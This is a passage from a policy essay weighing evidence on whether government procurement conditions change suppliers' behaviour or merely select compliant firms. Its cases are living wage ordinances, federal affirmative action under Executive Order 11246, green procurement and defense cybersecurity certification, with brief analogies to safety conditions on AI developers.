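Some selection also occurred among workers. Compulsory raises increased a job's pay by an average of 20%, or $2,600 a year. But the people holding those jobs at the time of the survey had gained only about $1,300 on average, because some of the original workers had left and been replaced by people from better-paid jobs. Of the workers hired after the raise, 22% had formal training, compared with 12% of those hired before it. Most firms had not changed their hiring standards, so the higher pay was probably attracting better-qualified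 applicants.

Two of the study's named authors had a conflict of interest because they worked for the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, which had belonged to the coalition behind the ordinance and was still part of a union campaign at the airport. The random sample and comparison group reduce the risk of bias, and the academic advisory board included David Neumark, the economist whose estimates living wage researchers have disputed most. A campaigner would also have little reason to invent the finding that most covered firms did not have to raise anyone's pay. I would worry more about the favorable findings on job losses, which the study estimates at 112 jobs, or about 1% of the covered jobs in affected firms.

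Another complication is that some of the effect the study attributes to the ordinance depended on unions. Almost two thirds of the jobs with compulsory raises were unionized, compared with 17% of all jobs in California, and 41% had been unionized before the ordinance applied to them. Unions monitored compliance and used the new wage as a starting point in bargaining. The same clause might change fewer firms in cities where nobody monitors compliance.

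The gap between the living wage and the state minimum wage also narrowed. The higher rate in the Los Angeles ordinance was 1.7 times California's minimum wage when the ordinance began, but only 1.5 times by 2004–05, after three increases in the state minimum. A fixed condition adds less as the general law gets closer to it, even if every contractor continues to comply.

### Whether contracts changed hands

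The ordinances may also have moved contracts away from firms that had won them by paying low wages. Brenner argues that they stop some bidders from undercutting others by paying less. If so, better-paying firms that used to lose on price should start to win.

The number of bids fell in some cities and rose or held steady in others. Baltimore re-bid 14 contracts after its ordinance took effect, and total bids fell from 93 to 76. Eight of the contracts attracted fewer bidders and three attracted more. Brenner and Luce's research in New England, as Brenner reports it, found 20% more bids on covered contracts in Hartford, no change in Boston on contracts open to competition, and a fall from 32 to 29 in New Haven. Nobody recorded what the departing and arriving bidders had paid their workers, so Baltimore may have lost low-wage firms that didn't want to raise wages, or firms of every kind for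 unrelated reasons.

After inflation, the cost of covered contracts fell in Boston and New Haven. In Hartford, the combined cost of security guards and temporary office staff rose by a third. Brenner and Luce attribute the difference to Hartford asking for bids at an hourly rate, which makes it easy for contractors to add the raise to the bill.

An official in Alexandria told Elmore that some incumbent contractors lost when the city put their contracts out to bid again. This is the most direct sign in these studies that contracts went to different firms, though the official thought the bidding process might be the reason. Several cities had opened contracts to competition for the first time in years when they adopted the living wage. An incumbent could have lost to a rival that paid better, or to a cheaper one that would have won years earlier if the city had sought bids.

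Among firms covered by Boston's living wage ordinance, Brenner and Luce compared those that had to raise wages with those that already paid enough. Full-time-equivalent employment grew almost 50% faster at the firms that raised wages, mostly because they moved part-time staff to full-time schedules. Brenner doesn't claim that higher wages caused the growth, which came during an economic boom. But the comparison shows that the ordinance raised pay at some contractors, and that they didn't have to shrink to comply.

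### The dispute over citywide effects

Surveys of contractors miss anyone outside the covered firms. Scott Adams and David Neumark looked at whole cities instead, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. In Adams and Neumark (2004), in *When Do Living Wages Bite?*, they compare cities that introduced or raised a living wage with cities that didn't, from 1996 to 2002. Their equation for the hourly wages of workers in the bottom tenth of each city's distribution is, in simplified form,

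ln(wage) = β · ln(minimum wage) + γ · max[ln(living wage), ln(minimum wage)] + controls

The maximum means that a city without a living wage has the minimum wage as its floor. Adams and Neumark control for workers' characteristics, permanent differences between cities, changes common to all cities, and separate time trends for cities with and without a living wage. The main estimate, γ, measures how much the pay of the lowest-paid workers changes when the living wage rises. They look for the effect after a year because the ordinances cover contracts only as cities renew them.

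They found that ordinances covering only city contractors had no detectable effect on wages or employment. Where ordinances also covered firms receiving business assistance, they estimated that a 10% higher living wage raised the pay of the bottom tenth by about 0.7% and reduced employment among the least skilled by about 1.8%. The wage effect was only weakly significant, while the evidence for the employment effect was much stronger.

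The first result is too imprecise to show that contractors changed nothing. The estimate for contractor-only laws is −0.006 with a standard error of 0.037, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.07. The top of that range is as large as the effect Adams and Neumark found for the broader laws. Surveyed contractors did raise pay in Boston, which is one of the contractor-only cities.

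Adams and Neumark suggest that contractor-only laws could have weak effects even with full compliance, because an employer can assign its better-paid staff to the city contract and its lower-paid staff to private work. Suppose a company has 100 cleaners, of whom 20 already earn the living wage at a bank's headquarters. If it sends those 20 to city hall and replaces them at the bank with lower-paid colleagues, it complies from the first day without giving anyone a raise. A developer could do something similar by reserving its best-tested model for the government and leaving its commercial models unchanged. A law that covered the whole firm would prevent this, but few living wage laws do. In Los Angeles, Fairris and colleagues found a few firms that had raised pay for staff outside the city contract to keep wages equal, so compliance sometimes spreads within a firm even when the law doesn't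 require it.

The estimates for business assistance laws have drawn more criticism. Brenner and two colleagues objected that the household survey contains hardly any of the affected workers. The Los Angeles ordinance applied to at most 7,600 people in a workforce of 4.4 million, and they calculated that a year of survey data on roughly 5,000 people would include about eight of those workers. Any change in the average must therefore come almost entirely from workers the ordinance did not cover. They also pointed out that more than half of the living wage observations came from cities where the state or federal minimum wage rose about a year after the ordinance, which is when Adams and Neumark were looking for an effect.

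A rough calculation supports the objection about coverage. If the living wage is 50% above the minimum, as it was in Los Angeles, Adams and Neumark's estimate implies that average pay in the bottom tenth rises by a little under 3%. In a workforce of 4.4 million, the bottom tenth is 440,000 people, and the 7,600 covered workers would be less than 2% of them. If only covered workers gained, each would have needed a raise of more than 150% to produce that increase, but the compulsory raises in Los Angeles averaged 20%.

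The critics also interviewed administrators in the relevant cities about business assistance, and found only one city where the living wage had ever applied to a development project. Elmore's table, by contrast, lists living wage conditions on some 27 to 30 subsidized projects a year across nine cities. The two counts may refer to different years, but neither is evidence that the conditions covered many workers. The National Employment Law Project's *Local Living Wage Laws and Coverage* (2011) also cautions that many cities with living wage provisions for business assistance award little or no assistance of the kind covered.

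Adams and Neumark responded to some of these criticisms. *Living Wage Effects* (2003) extended their data to 2002, adding an economic downturn, and again found higher wages and lower employment under the business assistance laws. Their equation controls separately for the minimum wage, with the same one-year lag, which partly answers the worry about timing. They also say that household data suit a different question from surveys of firms, because household data can pick up effects on workers whom an ordinance doesn't cover. If the effect is real, it should be weaker where the ordinance covers only narrow kinds of assistance. Their 2004 paper checked this and found that most of the estimated wage gain disappeared in those cities.

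Adams and Neumark conceded part of the argument about the explanation, however. Living wage laws that cover business assistance are more common in cities whose neighbors also have a living wage, and the neighbors' laws seemed to account for much of the effect of covering business assistance. This makes sense, because an employer working for several cities has less room to move staff around if they all require the same wage. But Adams and Neumark call their inference "fragile", because when they dropped three cities from the analysis, the result reversed and business assistance mattered again.

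I find the critics more convincing on what we can learn about covered firms from this evidence. Adams and Neumark acknowledge in the 2003 paper that the wage effects are much larger than they would expect, given how few contractors the ordinances cover. Something else must be contributing, perhaps uncovered employers following the ordinances' lead, the minimum wage or a statistical accident. The citywide results are therefore a poor guide to how many firms complied because of a condition, though the point about neighboring cities may well be right.

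### How much was selection

The 327 Los Angeles firms that did not have to raise pay, 69% of the total, cannot simply be counted as cases of selection, because selection requires awards to move between firms. An airline that leased its terminal before the ordinance and still leases it afterwards, at the same wages, has neither changed its pay nor displaced a competitor. For these 327 firms, the data show only that the condition did not change their wages. The study did not look at bidding, so we don't know how many of them won work from lower-paying rivals.

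The difference between trades is clearer than the overall split. In engineering, legal work and public relations, city contractors mostly employed professionals who earned far more than the living wage, so a condition at that level could not change what these firms paid or distinguish between them. Cleaning, security, parking and airline services employed many people below the living wage, and that is where firms raised pay. Forecasts made before the ordinances took effect show a similar pattern. Brenner cites an estimate that New York's subsidized firms, concentrated in finance, media and manufacturing, would face costs of 0.3% of revenue, compared with around 4% where an ordinance mainly affected low-wage businesses such as shops and restaurants. One forecast for Los Angeles predicted cost increases of 1% or less for 86% of covered businesses, and of more than 10% for about 7% of contractors.

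Business subsidies are where living wage ordinances are most likely to have influenced which firms received awards, because cities were choosing which employers to pursue. But many cities were already looking for well-paying firms before the ordinance, so the subsidies might have gone to the same firms without it.

Nobody can work out additionality for each trade from the Los Angeles figures. Cleaning companies made up 13% of the firms that had to raise pay, or about 19 firms, but Fairris and colleagues do not report how many cleaning companies held city contracts, because they screened out compliant firms before sampling. If the total was 20, nearly all of them had to raise pay, but if it was 60, about two thirds already paid the living wage.

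## Equality and environmental conditions on suppliers

Researchers had to ask managers at Los Angeles contractors what they would have paid without the living wage ordinance. Economists who study racial equality at US federal contractors have better records. For decades, large private employers have had to report to the government each year how many people of each race and sex work at each of their sites, even if they have no federal contracts. The reports show the makeup of a company's workforce before its first contract and, if it stopped selling to the government, after its last.

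### What Executive Order 11246 required

President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. Federal law already banned discrimination by all but the smallest private firms, but the order also required companies with federal contracts to make active efforts to prevent it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told agencies to have contractors certify that they run no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law.

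Miller (2017) describes the rules in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*. Firms with at least 25 employees and $10,000 a year in federal contracts had basic duties such as keeping hiring records. Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 also had to write an affirmative action plan for each shop, office or factory. The plan compared the share of minority workers and women in each type of job with their share of the qualified people the firm could reasonably recruit. If the firm fell short, it had to set goals and a timetable, and make a "good faith" effort to meet them.

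The order applied to the whole firm, so a retail chain that sold furniture to one federal agency had to comply in all its shops. Estimates of the share of US workers employed by covered firms range from a fifth to a quarter.

The order worked like a contract clause, because firms could write their plans after the contract began. Agencies did not consider the racial makeup of a bidder's workforce when awarding contracts, which rules out the most obvious way a selection effect could arise. The government could check compliance before an award only for very large contracts. Selection could still occur if firms with few minority workers decided that federal contracts weren't worth the trouble.

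The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), part of the Department of Labor, enforced the order. In 2004 it reviewed about 1% of covered establishments. Reviewers read the plan and the personnel data, and sometimes visited the site. If they found violations, the office asked for a written commitment or negotiated a settlement, which could include back pay. It collected $34.5 million that year for more than 9,000 workers. The government could also bar a company from federal contracts, but by 2001 it had barred only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held contracts since 1972. It later reinstated about 60% of the barred companies.

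### Comparing contractors with other firms

A company that already employs many Black workers may find federal contracts attractive because it has to change little to comply, while one that employs few may stay away. Contractors would then have better records of employing Black workers than other firms, even if the order had not changed how any firm hired.

Early studies tried to avoid this problem by comparing growth in Black employment rather than its level. *Measuring the Effect of an Anti-Discrimination Program* (Ashenfelter and Heckman) used data from 40,445 establishments for 1966 and 1970. *Does the Contract Compliance Program Work?* (Heckman and Wolpin, 1976) studied employers in Chicago and considered whether establishments with unusually many white men would avoid becoming contractors.

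In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment*, Leonard (1984) reports that the early studies generally found that Black men's share of jobs grew faster at contractors, but found little benefit for other groups. Their estimates of the effect varied widely. Heckman and Wolpin's estimate was 0.7 percentage points a year, about 20 times that of another early study.

Leonard's own data covered 68,690 establishments that filed reports in both 1974 and 1980 and had more than 16 million employees. Between those years, Black men's share of jobs rose by 0.82 percentage points more at contractors than at other establishments, after he controlled for size, growth, industry, region and the makeup of the workforce in 1974. At contractors that the government had reviewed, the share rose by about one point more. The whole program, including reviews, raised Black men's share at contractors by about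 one percentage point over six years, or 14% of its starting level. The corresponding gains were 11% for Black women and 2% for white women.

Leonard then tested for selection by examining which establishments were contractors in 1980. Those with the highest proportion of white men in 1974 were more likely to be contractors, the opposite of what we would expect if firms with poor records avoided contracts. Establishments where minority employment had grown fastest were not significantly more likely to hold contracts.

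This is decent evidence against the simplest kind of selection. But about five in six of the 1980 contractors had already been contractors in 1974, nine years after the order was issued, so the order may already have partly shaped their workforces by then. Leonard got similar results when he controlled for earlier contractor status, which helps. But he had data for only two years, so he couldn't tell when the growth at contractors began. If a contractor's Black workforce had been growing since 1970 for unrelated reasons, its growth would count towards the order's estimated effect.

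### Following the same firm

To address selection, Miller followed establishments from several years before their first federal contract. To see why this helps, suppose 15% of a contractor's employees are Black, compared with 10% at a similar firm that has never had a contract. Selection could explain the entire five-point gap.

In the year before its first contract, however, the contractor's figure was 13%, and five years later it was 15%. Comparing the firm with itself removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as its location or a long-serving owner's attitudes. If the firm started at 13% because it was already a fair employer, that advantage is in both figures and doesn't contribute to the 2-point rise.

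The two-point rise could still reflect a general trend. Suppose the share at firms without contracts in the same region rose by one point over the same five years. Subtracting that point leaves one point that the general trend doesn't explain.

The last step is to look at the years before the contract. If the firm's share was already rising faster than at other firms, the extra point is probably a continuation of that trend. If it moved in line with other firms until the contract and rose faster afterwards, the contract is a much more likely cause. Firms also win their first contracts in different years, so a recession or a new law in any one year can't produce the whole pattern.

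Miller did this for many establishments at once with an equation that is, in simplified form,

share_it = α_i + λ_rt + Σ_j θ_j · D_it(j) + controls

Here share_it is the Black percentage of employees at establishment i in year t, α_i captures the establishment's permanent characteristics, and λ_rt captures changes common to its region r in that year. D_it(j) equals 1 if year t is j years after the establishment's first contract and 0 otherwise, with negative j for years before the contract. Each θ_j measures how much the share differs from its level in the year before the contract, after accounting for the regional trend. If the order changed firms, rather than selection explaining the pattern, θ_j should be about zero before the contract and positive after it.

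The main sample had 36,030 establishments, from 8,532 firms, that became contractors and later stopped between 1978 and 2004. The comparison group was about 160,000 establishments that had never been contractors. The Black share of employees at future contractors followed the same trend as at other establishments until the first contract. It then began to rise and was about 0.88 percentage points higher after five years.

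| Period | Yearly change in the Black share of employees, relative to non-contractors |
|---|---|
| Before the first contract | −0.01 percentage points |
| After the first contract | +0.18 |
| Before losing contractor status | +0.32 |
| After losing contractor status | +0.17 |

The average establishment in the sample had 170 employees, so a rise of 0.88 percentage points meant one or two more Black workers than it would otherwise have had. That is a small change at one site, but Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole US workforce would have eliminated the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans over this period.

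In these data, establishments that already employed a larger share of Black workers also do not appear much more likely to become contractors. Shortly before their first contract, contractors had almost the same distribution of Black employment shares as establishments that never became contractors.

### What the before-and-after comparison leaves open

A firm may change for its own reasons at the same time as it wins a contract. For example, a new chief executive might decide both to sell to the government and to recruit more widely. The firm's record before the contract would look normal, so a researcher comparing firms would mistake the executive's effect for the order's. This seems unlikely to explain an average over thousands of firms, but the design cannot rule it out.

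A bigger concern is that a contract gives a firm more work as well as rules to follow. In a 2022 draft on the order, Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor cite research finding that construction firms employed 8% more people after winning a federal contract. Other research they cite suggests that war contracts affected the employment of minority groups before the order existed. If growing firms tend to hire more Black workers, part of the increase would have happened without any equality condition.

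Miller's results were similar when he looked within types of job, so contractors were not simply expanding the kinds of work in which more Black people were already employed. He also controlled for the size of the establishment. At establishments that remained contractors for more than six years, employment grew by only about 5% in the first five years and began to fall about two years before they stopped being contractors. The Black share of employees kept rising through that decline, so the volume of government work can't be the main explanation.

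The comparison group may also distort the estimates. If a contractor recruits Black workers who would otherwise have joined a firm without contracts, its share of Black workers rises and the other firm's falls, so the gap between them changes by more than the contractor's share does. Leonard expected an effective program to shift workers in this way. The estimates are therefore a better guide to what contractors did than to how much Black employment rose nationally.

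Miller's results also provide little evidence about companies that depend permanently on government contracts, such as large weapons makers, because he could not observe them before their first contract. A frontier developer that starts selling to governments after years of private business resembles the firms in his main sample more than a weapons maker does, but about half of the establishments in that sample were shops, which are very different businesses from a frontier developer.

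Finally, an average does not show additionality. A rise of 0.88 points could mean that every contractor hired slightly more Black workers, or that most did not change their hiring and a few changed it a lot.

### After the contract ended

More than half of the establishments that became contractors in Miller's data later lost that status, and with it their obligations under the order. Even so, the Black share of their employees rose by another 0.8 percentage points over the next five years, and the effect was still visible more than a decade later.

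The hope of winning another contract doesn't seem to explain the increase in Black employment at former contractors, because the increase was just as large at firms that never won another contract as at firms that did. It also didn't fade in the same way as their chance of getting a contract, which dropped quickly. About 55% of current contractors had a contract the next year, compared with 25% of those that had gone a year without one and 8% of those that had gone four years.

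Miller's explanation is that the order pushed employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants. A company might hire a personnel specialist, introduce a job test or build a relationship with a local school. Once it has paid for these, it has little reason to abandon them. Surveys he cites found that firms subject to the order used more formal screening methods than similar firms. But he couldn't observe the methods at the establishments in his own data, and he accepts that other explanations are possible. For example, new Black employees might refer friends for later vacancies, or managers might become less prejudiced.

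This persistence also helps explain why an earlier study, *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus, 2016), found such a small effect. It also used changes in firms' contractor status, covering 1973 to 2003. According to Miller, Kurtulus's estimates imply that becoming a contractor raised the Black share of a firm's employees by less than 0.1 percentage points, and that the gain disappeared as early as four years later.

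Kurtulus compared firms that were contractors in a given year with firms that were not. Some firms in the second group were former contractors that were still hiring more Black workers because of their time as contractors. If the order raises the share of Black workers by one point at current contractors, and half of the comparison firms are former contractors that have also gained one point, the comparison would show an effect of only half a point. Miller avoided this problem by comparing firms that had ever been contractors with firms that never had. Leonard's results from the 1970s fit this explanation, because Black men gained more at establishments that had stopped being contractors than at new contractors.

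The effects of other kinds of government preference may not last as well. *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, found that businesses owned by women and minorities gradually shrank after states stopped favoring them in contracts. But these preferences had rewarded firms for who owned them, so the firms had no new practice to keep.

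The revocation of Executive Order 11246 will be harder to study than the end of a single contract because it released every contractor from the obligation on the same day, leaving none still under the order for comparison.

### The same condition after 2000

The order seems to have stopped working long before its revocation. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, found no increase in the Black share of employees at firms that came under the order between 2001 and 2014. They also found no improvement in hiring or earnings, and similar results for other protected groups.

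They linked federal contract records to data on individual workers in 19 states, and compared new contractors with firms that would become contractors later. Amano-Patiño, Contractor and Aramburu (2023), in slides on the same project, also repeated Miller's analysis with the national reports he had used. The effect was smaller in 1990–2004 than over his full period, and had disappeared by 2001–2014. That decline can't easily be explained by the 19-state sample, which left out California, Texas and New York, or by the difference between their main method and Miller's.

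The $50,000 threshold makes it possible to separate the effect of the plan from the effect of winning work. A firm with a $55,000 contract gets about as much business as one with a $45,000 contract, but only the first has to write a plan. If plans change hiring, the two firms should diverge. They didn't, though the closest comparison used only about 2,600 observations and could have missed a small effect. Contracts also didn't cluster just under $50,000, which suggests that firms were not keeping contracts small to avoid the requirement.

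Amano-Patiño and colleagues found no improvement even among firms that employed too few minority workers by the order's own benchmark. The firms that became contractors in these years were, as they put it, "positively selected", but the fact that most contractors may already have met the standard doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement.

The researchers blame weak enforcement. OFCCP lost 28% of its staff between 2001 and 2010, and some contractors didn't know that the order applied to them. In the agency's review records, very few establishments had a plan, although some were too small, or had contracts too small, to need one.

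But even firms that underwent a review did not employ more Black workers afterwards, so a shortage of reviews cannot be the whole explanation. More reviews of the same kind would presumably have achieved little. Amano-Patiño and colleagues see a gap between complying with the law as written and making changes that affect the workforce. A company could satisfy a reviewer with a plan and good records, and carry on hiring as before.

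Leonard found that reviews in the 1970s added to the gains at contractors, so they seem to have worked better then. But they reached few firms, and reviewers often chose large establishments that already employed relatively many minority workers. Kalev and Dobbin, in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, found that compliance reviews were better than lawsuits at producing lasting change in organizations, but that their effect depended on the regulatory climate. A review probably matters more to a company that expects the government to follow up.

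It is unclear how much of the decline was due to enforcement. Leonard later found that the effect disappeared in the 1980s, after the Reagan administration cut the agency's funding, but Miller did not find this using his own method. Employers without contracts may also have adopted formal hiring methods over time, which would have reduced the order's additional effect.

### Environmental conditions

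No study of environmental conditions has used records covering as many years as these, and researchers have usually had to measure something other than a supplier's overall environmental conduct.

Lundberg, Marklund and their co-authors studied whether environmental requirements in Swedish cleaning contracts made firms less likely to bid, and found at most a weak effect. The firms may already have met the requirements, or they may not have expected the authorities to check, since few authorities had said they would. In either case, the requirements probably changed little about how the firms cleaned.

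Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied a condition that seems to have had more influence. Some Californian cities required new municipal buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green buildings under which an outside body certifies each project. Voluntary certification by private developers grew faster in these cities than in similar ones without such a rule, and more local building professionals obtained LEED qualifications.

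Their explanation is that property developers and the building trade had been waiting for each other. Architects have little reason to learn a standard that no client requests, and clients hesitate to request one that few local architects know. When a city orders a few green buildings, architects have a reason to learn the standard, and private clients can then hire them. This is a change effect that reaches firms without government contracts, so a study of contractors alone would miss it.

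Cities whose residents care about the environment may be more likely to adopt such a rule, and might have had more green private buildings even without it. Simcoe and Toffel reduced this problem by matching each city with similar ones, and they also used statistical methods designed to isolate the rule's effect. But residents' concern for the environment is hard to measure, and a city council may act just as that concern is growing. The growth in local expertise is more persuasive evidence, because their explanation predicts it.

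In *Does Green Public Procurement Trigger Environmental Innovations?*, Krieger and Zipperer (2022) linked German firms' answers to an innovation survey with records of public contracts. Winning a contract with environmental criteria increased a firm's probability of introducing a more environmentally friendly product by about 20 percentage points. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for the effect. These contracts had no significant effect on whether firms made their production processes greener.

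Selection could explain some of this, because a firm about to launch a greener product is more likely to bid for a green contract and to win it. The survey also relies on firms to judge their own innovations. But if green contracts simply went to greener companies, one might expect the winners to improve their production processes as well. The difference between products and processes makes more sense if firms were responding to what the buyer would see, since a public authority handles the product it buys and rarely visits the factory.

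### Where conditions changed firms

These results don't show whether equality or environmental conditions have the larger effect, because a rise of 0.88 percentage points in a workforce share and a rise of 20 points in the chance of a new product have no common scale. The evidence that a change lasted is much better for equality conditions, because Miller followed firms for years after they stopped being contractors. Krieger and Zipperer's result concerns new products, which a firm could later withdraw.

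Heavy penalties do not explain which conditions worked. The government hardly ever barred a company under Executive Order 11246, even in the years when contractors were changing their practices. Firms may have complied because compliance paid for itself after the initial effort, which would also explain why they kept complying when the obligation ended. AI developers could keep some safety practices and drop others. A company that has built a system for securing its model weights may well keep it after a contract ends, but it has to pay for dangerous-capability tests again with every new model.

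The buyer's ability to verify compliance seems to have mattered more. An outside body issues LEED certificates, so a city can tell whether a building complies without sending its own inspectors. Most of the Swedish cleaning contracts had no announced monitoring. Under Executive Order 11246 after 2000, reviewers could easily check whether a company had a plan, but judging whether it had made a good-faith effort to carry out the plan was much harder.

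The government's share of the market does not predict the results well. Federal contractors employed at least a fifth of the US workforce both when the order was effective and when it was not. Municipal buildings are a small part of a city's construction, yet the LEED rules appear to have influenced private developers, because a few public projects gave local architects enough reason to learn the standard. The government's share of each supplier's sales may matter more. That would fit the German finding that the firms that changed were small and medium-sized, but none of these studies measured that share.

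## Security and accessibility conditions on technology suppliers

A buyer can't easily tell how well a supplier guards its computer networks until someone breaks in, whereas a city can look up whether an outside body has certified a building. Buyers of AI have a similar problem with most safety practices, so the US government's experience with security conditions is probably the closest guide to what a safety condition would do.

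### Contractors that vouched for themselves

The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies, roughly three quarters of them small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Many of these companies hold controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings for a part, which isn't secret but must be protected under government rules. Since 2016 the department has required companies that hold it to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For example, they must ask users for a second proof of identity at login and fix known software flaws.

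At first, contractors only had to state that they complied. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) reports that a 2019 audit of nine contractors found they were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. It also cites a 2022 department report on audits of 117 suppliers, which identified hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 defense suppliers the same year, 70% claimed to comply based on their own assessment, but only 13% met the minimum.

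None of these figures is a good estimate of how many contractors were out of compliance. The sample of nine is tiny. If all 117 suppliers had to meet 110 requirements each, even 900 failures would be only 7% of the 12,870 total. The survey has the most striking numbers, but it relies on respondents' answers rather than inspections of their networks. Still, all three sources suggest noncompliance, and the gap between 70% and 13% is too large to be explained by a few dishonest firms.

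The department was partly at fault. In 2019 its Inspector General found that government documents often lacked the markings that show contractors what to protect, and that officials had not verified contractors' network security. The department introduced annual training for its staff in 2020, three years after the requirements became mandatory for suppliers.

A firm can also wrongly claim compliance without lying. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits outside assessors for the department, had to meet the same 110 requirements. It says it learned from a practice assessment, and then from a government one, that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" despite its best efforts. Its explanation is that IT staff who report a gap are reporting their own shortcomings to their boss. The Cyber AB exists because of outside certification and has an interest in calling self-assessment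 a failure, but its explanation fits what the auditors found.

### What the certification demands

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were doing what they had already promised. It added new security requirements only at the top level. In the current version, according to GAO, the required level depends on how sensitive the contract's information is.

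| Level | Information the firm handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself, or an outside assessor if the information is defense-related, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

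CMMC sets a minimum for eligibility, because a bidder must have the required level by the time of the award. Firms at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A subcontractor that handles controlled information also needs an outside assessment if the main contract requires one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

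The first version would have required most suppliers to pass an on-site inspection before they could win a contract. Suppliers and some government agencies objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, shortly before he became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private assessors would be deciding who could bid, which he considered the government's job. After 850 public comments, the department cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085, as Schoemaker reports.

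### What 2,000 certificates can tell us

By August 2026, about 2,000 contractors had obtained a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, according to The Cyber AB. Greenberg Traurig notes that the department expected 35% of its suppliers to need one, which would be about 70,000 firms. So roughly 3% of those firms had been certified, most of them presumably before any contract required it.

These firms may have closed their gaps because they knew the condition was coming. But if the survey's 13% is roughly right, about 9,000 of the 70,000 firms already met the standard. That is more than four times the number of certificates, so every certificate could have gone to a firm that already complied. A certificate records the state of a network on the day of the assessment, so it can't show which explanation is right.

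The potential for change was large among defense suppliers because most apparently did not yet comply, whereas most Los Angeles contractors already paid the living wage.

The firms would also have needed assessors. If 70,000 firms each need an assessment every three years, assessors must complete about 23,000 a year, or more than 200 for each of the 110 or so authorized assessor companies. That is well over ten times the pace so far. The Cyber AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028, but GAO found that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage. The department could issue waivers, though GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program. Without waivers, a shortage of assessors would turn a change effect into a selection effect, because a firm that had made all the required changes could still lose a contract while it waited for an assessment.

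Suppliers can comply only on paper even when an outside assessor checks them. To pass its own government assessment, The Cyber AB wrote some risk assessments only to match the wording that assessors look for. It says that requiring a second proof of identity at login was the most valuable requirement against the attacks contractors report most, and that much of the documentation cost more than it was worth in security. Outside checks seem to have made the organization more secure but also added paperwork.

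### What a false statement can cost

The government's main legal tool against false claims of compliance is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which helps because a company's IT staff are often the only people who know a security statement is false.

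In November 2026 the Department of Justice announced that two related defense and aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle a False Claims Act case. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the companies allegedly claimed payment between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing that they didn't meet their contracts' security terms. For long periods they allegedly had no written plan for securing their systems, had not put all the required protections in place, and reported inaccurate assessments. They allegedly also stored protected information with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met federal standards. The government did not point to any break-in and treated the false claim of security as the harm.

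The $13 million settlement is large, though it resolved the allegations without a court ruling on them. A contractor that could save $2 million by leaving out some of the protections would still expect to gain by lying if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 15%. ILC also paid almost nine years after the first alleged false claim, and that delay weakens the deterrent further because the managers who sign such statements may have moved on by then.

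The Act is also a poor remedy for honest mistakes. If a firm makes a reasonable effort to assess itself and misses half its gaps, it has probably not lied, but the buyer is no safer than if it had. An outside assessor could find those gaps before the award.

### Who can spread the cost

An outside check costs more than a self-assessment. The department's published estimates for a single assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. Schoemaker cites a later estimate of about $14,300 a year for self-assessment and $37,000 for outside certification. Across some 80,000 companies, the difference comes to $1.8 billion a year.

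Companies report much higher costs. Lyndon Lattie told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that his five-person company was quoted just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. GovConWire reported that the Small Business Administration put the cost at up to $600,000.

The annual estimate of $37,000 leaves out the cost of putting the 110 protections in place, while Lattie's quote covered preparation, the assessor's fee and any fixes needed to pass. Contractors' existing contracts already required those protections. A firm that had them in place would have little to fix, so part of the $200,000 was probably for protections the firm should already have had. High costs of this kind burden small firms, but they are also a sign that certification would improve a firm's security. A firm that gets certified cheaply is more likely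 to have been compliant all along.

The burden falls more heavily on small firms. Lattie's quote works out at $40,000 per employee. If a company with 500 employees paid five times as much in total, it would pay only $2,000 per employee. Some costs, such as the assessor's fee, grow with the size of a firm's network, but a small firm has to write many of the same plans and policies as a large one and has fewer contracts over which to spread the cost. At $37,000 a year, certification would take 7.4% of defense sales for a firm that sells $500,000, and 0.07% for one that sells $50 million.

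The Cyber AB disputes the claim that small firms can't comply. About 80% of the authorized assessor companies are small businesses, and most have met the 110 requirements. But these companies sell cybersecurity services, so they have the expertise in-house, and they must pass to enter the assessment business. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a small machine shop could comply.

Government buyers can unintentionally raise the cost of compliance by marking too much information as controlled. Small contractors told the House subcommittee that this happens, and that a firm must then secure a whole package of documents when only a few pages are sensitive. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said that specialists such as heat-treatment firms need the full engineering drawings to do their work. If they can't meet the security requirements, the supply chain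 may lose them. Clearer marking would let some of these firms stay without weakening protection for sensitive information.

### The pause of 2026

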